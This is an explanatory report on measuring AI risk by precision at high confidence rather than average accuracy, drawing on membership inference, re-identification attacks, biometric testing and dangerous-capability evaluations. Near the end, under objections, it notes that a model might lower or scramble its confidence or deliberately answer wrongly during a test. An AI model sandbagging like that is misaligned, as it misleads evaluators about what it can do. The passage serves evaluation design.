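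The right measure also depends on which errors matter. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends recall at a low false positive rate for privacy audits, but balanced accuracy when both kinds of error are about equally bad. For copyright enforcement, where missing a member is worse, it recommends limiting the share of members missed and measuring how many non-members the attack can rule out.

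A low false positive rate guarantees high precision only if members are common. In the test by Carlini and colleagues, half the images were members, so LiRA's precision at a false positive rate of 0.1% was about 99%. If only 1% of the images had been members, precision would have been 46%. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) raises this objection because a training set is usually a small part of the population it comes from.

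Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured how much this matters. Earlier tests had set the threshold using the target model's known members, which a real attacker wouldn't have. LiRA's precision was 100% when they set the threshold the same way. They then set it using only shadow models, and attacked a classifier trained with standard methods that reduce memorisation. The false positive rate averaged 0.033%, against a target of 0.001%. Precision was 91% when one image in ten was a member and 67% when one in 100 was. So recall at a low false positive rate can also overstate what an attacker could do.

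Testing only one attack can also understate a dangerous capability. Wang and colleagues found that different attacks with the same false positive rate often identify different members of the training set. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they found five times as many members by combining several attacks as by using the best single attack.

Most of these results are for image classifiers. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that LiRA's AUROC stays below 0.7 for language models trained in the usual way. That suggests the attack is weak overall, but a low AUROC doesn't rule out some reliable identifications, as the overconfident version of system B showed.

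### How biometric testers report errors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that searches a database for a person by face or iris. NIST fixes the false positive rate for people who aren't in the database and reports the share of searches that miss someone who is. Like recall at a low false positive rate, this miss rate doesn't depend on the base rate.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested face searches in a database of 12 million people. With good photos, the best software ranked the right person first in almost 99.9% of searches for people in the database. But when the programs were set to return a match in only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the database, the two best programs missed 3–5% of the people who were in it, and the other leading programs missed more than 8%. Limiting false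 positives therefore made the miss rate roughly 30 times higher or more, even for the best software.

Grother and colleagues use the figure without a threshold for investigations, where people review every list of candidates, and the figure with a threshold for systems that handle too many searches for staff to review.

In its current tests of iris recognition, NIST ranks developers by their misses at a false positive rate of 1%. Stricter limits can reveal differences that this ranking hides. For one program, NIST reported these results in 2026:

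| How NIST counts misses | Both eyes | One eye |
|---|---|---|
| The right person isn't the closest match | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| At a false positive rate of 1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| At a false positive rate of 0.1% | 0.6% | 11.3% |

Without a threshold, the program misses about twice as many people when it uses one eye instead of both. At the strictest setting, it misses more than 18 times as many. An operator who needed very few false positives would learn little from the result without a threshold.

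### One high score, two very different lists

A single system's precision can also vary a lot from the top of its ranking to the bottom, as in a contested 2018 study. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang used photos from a dating site to predict whether people were gay. Given five photos each of a gay man and a straight man, their system could tell which was gay 91% of the time. As The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality* points out, this figure applies only to such pairs. It is an AUROC of 0.91, not the share of people the system would classify correctly in a real population.

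The researchers also ranked 1,000 men, about 70 of whom were gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay and 53 were wrongly labelled. Nine of the top ten were gay, though ten names are too few to establish a precision of 90%. The 91% doesn't measure the precision of either list. The top 100 included about two thirds of the gay men, compared with about 13% for the top ten. A government that wanted to persecute gay men and didn't care about mistakes could use the longer list, while a blackmailer might prefer the shorter one.

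The main criticism is about what the system had learned. Kosinski and Wang attributed much of its success to facial structure, but *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, an essay that draws on a survey of 8,000 Americans, argues that it may have relied on grooming, presentation and lifestyle. In Kosinski and Wang's composite faces, for example, the average straight woman seems to wear eyeshadow and the average lesbian doesn't.

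Why the ranking worked affects where else it would work. If the system relied on how people present themselves on dating sites, it could fail on passport photos or in a country with different fashions. *A Replication Study* (2019) tested the approach on an independent dataset, and Kosinski and Wang count it as one of two successful replications. Replication makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, but it doesn't show that the ranking would work for people who are hiding their orientation.

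### What tests of dangerous capabilities measure

For biology and cybersecurity, researchers often want to know how much a model adds to what people could already do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all committed to tracking this, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). But the companies use such different tasks and criteria that their results are hard to compare.

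Vaccaro and colleagues propose a common measure, the uplift ratio, which is people's performance with a model divided by their performance without it. Performance can mean accuracy, speed or the quality of the work, so any weakness in the chosen measure also affects the ratio.

Suppose an investigator without AI can identify 20 of the 1,000 account owners and is sure of all 20. If we measure performance by the number of correct names, the uplift ratio is 25 for system A and 15 for system B. If we measure it by the number of correct names at 90% precision, system A's ratio is 1, because the investigator still has only the original 20 names. System B's ratio is at least 4.7, so it looks more dangerous than system A by this measure but less dangerous by the first.

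*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what frontier model evaluations should measure, including who the actor is, which obstacle the model removes, and how much the model changes the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of an attack. The list doesn't separate the reliability of all outputs from the reliability of those an operator would choose to use.

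CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The odds ratio doesn't show whether the participants could tell a feasible protocol from a useless one. If they couldn't, someone who wanted to use the protocols might still waste months on the wrong one.

Readers usually can't work out precision at a given confidence themselves, because they would need the confidence score and outcome for each answer, and an average contains neither. Vaccaro and colleagues say that many attempts to provoke harmful outputs from models are made in private and lead only to "terse system card summaries" (a system card is the report a developer publishes about a model).

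Privacy research offers a better example. Lermen and colleagues report recall at 90% and 99% precision, while Wen and Li, and Desai and colleagues, report how often confident identifications are right. Developers could report similar measures for other tasks in which an operator chooses among many uncertain outputs, such as picking targets for fraud.

### When other measures are better

For much of cybersecurity, precision at high confidence would be the wrong main measure. Attackers who can test their own results can keep trying, so the useful figure is how often a model succeeds at least once in several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

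1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Here too, the average understates what the model can do. Testers also can't calculate the success rate over several attempts from the average alone. A model could average 5% by succeeding half the time on one target in ten and never on the others. After 50 attempts on each target, it would have succeeded on only about 10% of the targets. Testers therefore have to give the model repeated attempts at the same targets.

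Cheap checks also make system A more profitable than system B. Suppose a right name is worth 1,000 and the operator checks each name before acting on it. If a check costs 400, checking all of system A's names gains 100,000, while checking system B's top 100 gains 54,000. If a check costs 600, checking system A's names loses 100,000, while checking system B's top 100 still gains 34,000. The two are equally profitable when a check costs about 450.

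For tasks with many steps, testers should measure success on the whole task, because a single mistake can ruin the attempt. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of going right, the model completes the whole task only 36% of the time, compared with 82% if each step has a 99% chance. High accuracy on individual steps can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Biology may be an example. CSIS cites evidence that a model helped non-experts write protocols, but it also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of steps. Accumulated errors could explain this, but so could a lack of practical skill, which a better protocol wouldn't fix.

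Confidence can still matter in such tasks if it shows which steps to check. Suppose 15 of the 20 steps go right 99% of the time and the other five only 84% of the time. The whole task again succeeds about 36% of the time. If the model marks the five doubtful steps and the operator corrects every mistake in them, the success rate rises to about 86%. An expert might be able to make those corrections, but a novice might learn only that the plan is likely to fail.

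## How can precision at high confidence be measured reliably?

A tester can find out how many names an operator could act on by running the system on cases with known answers, recording a confidence score for each answer, and counting the errors above a threshold. This is harder than measuring average accuracy. Few answers pass a high threshold, so the test needs many cases. A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the results will also tend to pick one that had few errors above it by chance.

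### What to report

The table below lists what a full report would contain. The example is the test in which Lermen and colleagues searched Hacker News for the accounts of 987 LinkedIn users.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall at 90%, 95% and 99% precision | 54.2% at 90%, 50.0% at 98%, 45.1% at 99% |
| Coverage at each level | About 60%, 51% and 45% |
| False positive rate for people with no match | Not measured, since everyone had a match |
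| Base rate | 100% |
| How the system produced its confidence scores | The model that checked each match stated a number |
| Intervals | 42.1–48.2% for recall at 99% precision |
| Results by group | Given for the film test, by number of films mentioned |

Results need to be reported at more than one level of precision, because operators differ in how many errors they can tolerate. When Geifman and El-Yaniv counted only the network's first guess in their ImageNet test, they could accept its answers on 23% of images at an error rate of 2%, 43% at 5%, and 60% at 10%. Someone who read only the 23% figure would badly underestimate how useful the network is to an operator who can tolerate more errors.

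The method used to score the model's confidence matters just as much, because an operator can get many usable answers with one method and almost none with another. Testers should try several methods and report the best, since an operator can also try several and use the best.

An overall calibration error can't replace these figures. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and is perfectly calibrated except on the 100 it scores at 99%, of which only 90 are right. Its expected calibration error is below 0.1 percentage points, yet ten of its most confident answers are wrong instead of one. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a measure that counts each error as 1 ÷ (1 − confidence) and averages over all answers. A calibrated system scores about 1. On the 100 answers alone, this system scores 10, because it makes ten times as many errors as its confidence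 implies.

### The curve of error against coverage

A tester can sort the answers from most to least confident and plot the error rate among accepted answers against coverage, the share of all answers that are accepted. The curve shows every operating point at once. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes it as a standard way to compare systems. At 100% coverage, the curve gives the ordinary average error.

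System A, which got 500 of 1,000 names right but gave them all the same confidence, has a flat curve at 50%. System B's curve stays at about 6% until coverage reaches 10%, crosses system A's at about 26% coverage, and ends at 70% at full coverage. An operator can use the curves to see which system is better at any coverage.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) points out that this area estimates the average error for someone who picks a coverage level at random. No real operator chooses coverage that way. Lower is better, so system A, with an area of 0.50, looks safer to rely on than system B, with about 0.54. But an operator who needs 90% precision could use only system B.

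In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) also criticise the area under the risk-coverage curve, arguing that it gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. Each one raises the error rate at every later coverage level, most of all where few answers have been accepted. On one set of images, a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better score because its competitor had made a handful of such errors. The paper proposes averaging, across coverage levels, the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, which gives these errors less weight. Using this measure changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

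That is a better summary for researchers who want to improve methods in general, but it doesn't help with systems A and B. System A scores 0.25 and system B 0.32, so system A still looks better. Traub and colleagues themselves recommend specific operating points for specific applications. A few confident errors may make a system unusable for an operator who needs very high precision.

Average accuracy doesn't reveal these points either. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) measured what share of images each of 523 classifiers could accept while staying 99% accurate on the accepted images. Only vision transformers could accept more than 30%, and they accepted far more than other classifiers of similar average accuracy.

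Some recent evaluations report both a summary measure and results at particular points. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, gives coverage at a range of target error rates. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, gives the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage. Those levels suit a tool that should answer most questions, but they would not show what makes system B dangerous, since its reliable answers are all in the 10% it is most confident about.

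### How many test cases does it take?

Suppose a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that precision is at least 99%. If the true precision were exactly 99%, the chance that n accepted answers were all correct would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. The tester therefore needs 299 accepted answers with no errors, and more if there are any errors. At 10% coverage, getting 299 accepted answers takes about 3,000 test cases.

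| Precision to show | Accepted answers needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors | Test cases at 10% coverage, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 290 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 590 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 2,990 |

System B's result looks less certain by this standard. With six errors among 100 accepted names, the tester can be 95% confident only that precision is at least 88.5%. With six errors, the tester would need 116 accepted names to show that precision is at least 90%.

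These numbers are minimums, and a system with more than 99% precision will often fail a test that small. If the true precision is 99.5%, the chance of 299 right answers in a row is only 22%. To have an 80% chance of showing that such a system exceeds 99% precision, a tester needs about 1,900 accepted answers, or 19,000 test cases at 10% coverage. A failed test may mean only that the test was too small, which matters if a developer presents the failure as evidence of safety.

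On Hacker News, Lermen and colleagues' attack made four errors among about 449 accepted matches. Its measured precision was 99.1%, which supports a true precision of at least 98%. When the attack used search alone, it found 43 people at 99% precision. It must have made no errors, since a single one would have lowered precision to 98%. Even so, 43 correct matches without an error only support a true precision of at least 93%. The published intervals cover recall and take precision as given, so they don't reflect this uncertainty.

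At 99% precision, mistakes in the answer key also matter. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect system will appear to have 99% precision. Traub and colleagues found that the most confident errors in their image tests were often ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. Lermen and colleagues found four extra Hacker News accounts belonging to people in their test and had to add them to the key. If the attack had returned all four and the key had omitted them, the number of errors counted at 99% precision would have doubled. Testers should therefore check every confident error by hand.

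Testers need a separate sample to measure the false positive rate. Suppose recall is 45%, one person in 100 has a match, and the tester wants to show a precision of 90%. Ignoring mismatches, the false positive rate then has to be below about 0.05%. To show that, the tester has to run the system on about 5,900 people with no match and get no false positives. If only one person in 1,000 has a match, the tester needs about 60,000 such people.

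### Why the threshold needs a separate test

All these sample sizes assume the tester fixed the threshold before looking at the results. Suppose instead that a tester tries ten thresholds, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. Thresholds on the same ranked list select overlapping items, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

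Good ranking doesn't remove the problem. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an exact counterexample to an earlier method, which accepts the largest set of answers for which a running total of errors is within a limit. If the target error rate is 10%, each accepted right answer lowers the total by 0.1 and each wrong one raises it by 0.9. The total can therefore rise above the limit and fall back again, so the search for the largest set tends to stop just after a lucky run of right answers. The error rate on new cases can then exceed the target. Wang and colleagues start from a threshold known to be safe and let the search go only a limited distance past it.

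The effect can be small when there is plenty of data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) used 1,000 images to set thresholds for 90% accuracy, and the uncorrected method fell just short of the target. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tests language models that judge answers, and thresholds chosen without a correction also controlled errors in practice. High precision at low coverage is a harder case because the result depends on only a few accepted answers.

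A tester can correct for searching for a threshold by demanding stronger evidence at each one tried, or can choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it once on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares these two methods. Its system accepts an answer to a mathematics problem only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, supports it strongly enough. The goal was to use 151 problems to show with 95% confidence that at most 15% of accepted answers were wrong.

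Because there were 125 combinations of thresholds to choose from, the correction cut each one's allowed chance of passing by luck from 5% to 0.04%. A combination then needed at least 49 accepted answers to pass, even if all of them were right. The system found a proof for only 28% of problems, or about 42 out of 151, so it could hardly have passed. It failed in all 20 random splits of the data, although about 93% of the answers it accepted were right. Choosing the threshold on a separate set lowered the minimum to 19 accepted answers, and the system passed in 12 of the 20 splits. With a better tool for translating problems into Lean, the system found proofs for 79% of problems and passed in 17 splits with the correction and in all 20 with the separate set.

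For a precision of 99%, correcting for 125 thresholds would raise the minimum from 299 accepted answers to 779. Choosing the threshold on a separate dataset will usually take fewer cases overall. Lermen and colleagues did something similar on Reddit, where they tuned the attack on one dataset and reported results from another. But a figure such as recall at 99% precision still depends on a threshold chosen from the same results it describes. To estimate the precision an operator would get, a tester should fix the threshold on the first dataset and report the precision it gives on the second, even if that is 97% instead of 99%.

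### Conformal privacy auditing

Another approach produces a set of candidates instead of trying to show that a single name is right. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for organisations that want to publish anonymised documents. For each document, the test returns a set of people that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. A small set means the attacker has nearly identified the person, so the organisation can withhold the document or remove more details.

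The method uses conformal prediction, which turns any score into a set of answers with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. For each calibration document, where the right person is already known, the attack gives every candidate a probability. The document's score is the sum of the probabilities of the right person and everyone ranked at least as high. If the attack gives its top three candidates 50%, 20% and 15%, and the third is the right person, the score is 0.85. A low score means the attack did well.

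With 100 calibration documents and a rate of 95%, the cutoff is the 96th smallest score. The set for a new document contains every candidate whose score is at or below this cutoff. The true person's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the calibration scores, so the set includes that person with a probability of at least 96 ÷ 101, or 95.05%. Using the 95th smallest score as the cutoff would guarantee only 94.06%.

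This method works for any attack, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the calibration and test documents are exchangeable. That means their order carries no information, as when someone draws both at random from the same collection. The 95% is an average over possible calibration samples. With only 100 calibration documents, the actual rate for a particular cutoff could easily be from 91% to 98%.

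Huang and colleagues tested the method on court records, biographies, blog posts and descriptions of people. The attacker could choose among 1,268 court cases, 1,000 biographies, or about 400 descriptions in each category. The table gives results at 95%.

| Documents | What the attacker has | Top guess right | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court records | Basic case data | 5.2% | 1,268 |
| Court records | Keywords for each case | 97.3% | 1 |
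| Court records with more clues removed | Keywords for each case | 87.2% | 4 |
| Biographies | Profiles | 36.2% | 264 |
| Biographies | Profiles, with clues extracted by a Llama model | 42.0% | 189 |
| Blog posts | One other post by each author | 8.7% | 222 |
| Blog posts | Ten other posts by each author | 20.9% | 176 |
| Descriptions of famous people | Original descriptions | 47.0% | 120 |
| Descriptions of famous people | The same, with clues extracted by a Llama model | 51.0% | 90 |

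The attacker's background knowledge made the biggest difference. Court records that looked safe against an attacker with basic case data were almost completely identifiable to one with keywords. The chosen rate also affected the size of the sets. For the court records with more clues removed, the median set had 19 people at 99%, four at 95%, and one at 90%.

#### A set that contains the right name

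A method can meet this guarantee even if its precision is well below 95% when it returns a single name. Suppose it returns one name for 100 of 1,000 documents and a large set of names for the other 900. If 70 of the single names are right and 880 of the large sets contain the right person, the method has included the right person for 95% of the documents. But an operator who acted on the single names would be wrong 30% of the time.

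An attack can also be useful even when its median set is large. For famous people, the top guess was right about half the time, even though the median set had 120 names. If the attack's confidence showed which guesses were right, an operator could act on those and ignore the rest. The median set size doesn't indicate whether that is possible, so it can't replace recall at high precision. Huang and colleagues do recommend looking first at the smallest sets, where the risk is highest.

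The two measures have different uses. An organisation that publishes interviews needs to know how far an attacker could narrow down each interviewee's identity, while someone assessing a model needs to know how many people an operator could reliably name.

### Objections to the measure

A threshold that works in a test may fail elsewhere. When Huang and colleagues calibrated their method for an attacker with ten blog posts per author and tested it on one with a single post, its sets of candidates contained the right author 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. When they limited the attack on descriptions of fictional people to its top 50 candidates, the right candidate was missing 16% of the time, and no cutoff could restore it. They advise recalibrating whenever the documents, the model or the prompt changes.

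An operator faces the same difficulty and often has fewer known answers than a tester. Measured precision may therefore overstate what an operator would achieve on a new population, but it is still useful for comparing models. Testers can estimate the overstatement by setting the threshold on one population, such as professors, and measuring precision at that threshold on another, such as actors.

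A model might also understate its confidence or ability during a test. If it lowers all its confidence scores but keeps them in the same order, recall at a given precision doesn't change. If it scrambles the scores, testers can still estimate confidence from repeated answers or a second model's judgement. But if it deliberately gives wrong answers, both recall and average accuracy will be too low. A high result therefore shows that a model can do a task, but a model with a low result may also be able to do it.

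Publishing operating points could help attackers, because the exact threshold for a particular model would save them the work of testing it on known cases. The public doesn't need that number to understand the risk, so developers can publish recall and error rates and give the thresholds only to outside evaluators, though an attacker may still conclude from the recall figure alone that an attempt is worthwhile. Lermen and colleagues similarly published their results but withheld their matching code and processed data. They argued that moderately skilled attackers could already do the same with available models, while users and platforms needed a warning. Withholding these details makes it hard for other researchers to check the results, so someone independent should have access to them.

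Many people can be wrongly flagged even when precision is high. At 99% precision, an operator who acts on 100,000 names harms about 1,000 people who were wrongly flagged. Operators who face no consequences for errors may also use a much lower threshold than the one in the report. A report should include the number of people wrongly flagged at each threshold and the full precision curve, because some operators would accept lower precision.

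Those errors may fall mostly on one group. Jones and colleagues call this an "insidious failure mode" because abstention usually raises average accuracy and so appears to work. Measuring precision for each group requires a much larger test. Showing 99% precision for each of five groups takes at least 1,495 accepted answers in total, or about 15,000 test cases at 10% coverage. For small groups, a tester may have to settle for showing 90% precision, which takes 29 accepted answers per group.

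Precision also depends on the base rate, so a developer could make a model look harmless or dangerous just by choosing the mix of test cases. If the report gives recall, the mismatch rate and the false positive rate separately for each threshold, readers can calculate precision for any population.

Biometric testers, like researchers on membership inference, already fix the false positive rate. Dermalog's software missed nobody in one category of NIST's fingerprint tests at a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, according to Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark*. The result would mean little without that limit, because a program can miss nobody by flagging everyone.

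### Should it replace average accuracy?

Testers should still report average accuracy. It is the better measure when the user is a stalker with a single target or an operator who can easily check every answer, and it takes far fewer test cases. A thousand cases are enough to measure average accuracy to within about three percentage points. At 10% coverage, the same thousand cases yield only 100 accepted answers, which is too few to establish 99% precision even if all of them are right. For rare or expensive tasks, such as laboratory work, a tester may never have enough cases to establish precision that high.

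Precision at high confidence should take priority when an operator can choose among many uncertain outputs and loses a lot by checking them or acting on wrong ones. Large-scale re-identification is the clearest example.

A single test can measure both average accuracy and precision at high confidence, as long as the tester records a confidence score for each answer. Average accuracy comes from the point on the error-coverage curve where coverage is 100%. The extra expense comes from the larger sample, which a developer can limit by starting small. If 300 cases at 10% coverage yield 30 accepted answers and ten are wrong, precision at that threshold is almost certainly below 90%, and a larger test at the same threshold would be wasted. If all 30 are right, precision is probably at least 90%, and the developer has good reason to pay for the 3,000 cases that could show 99%.
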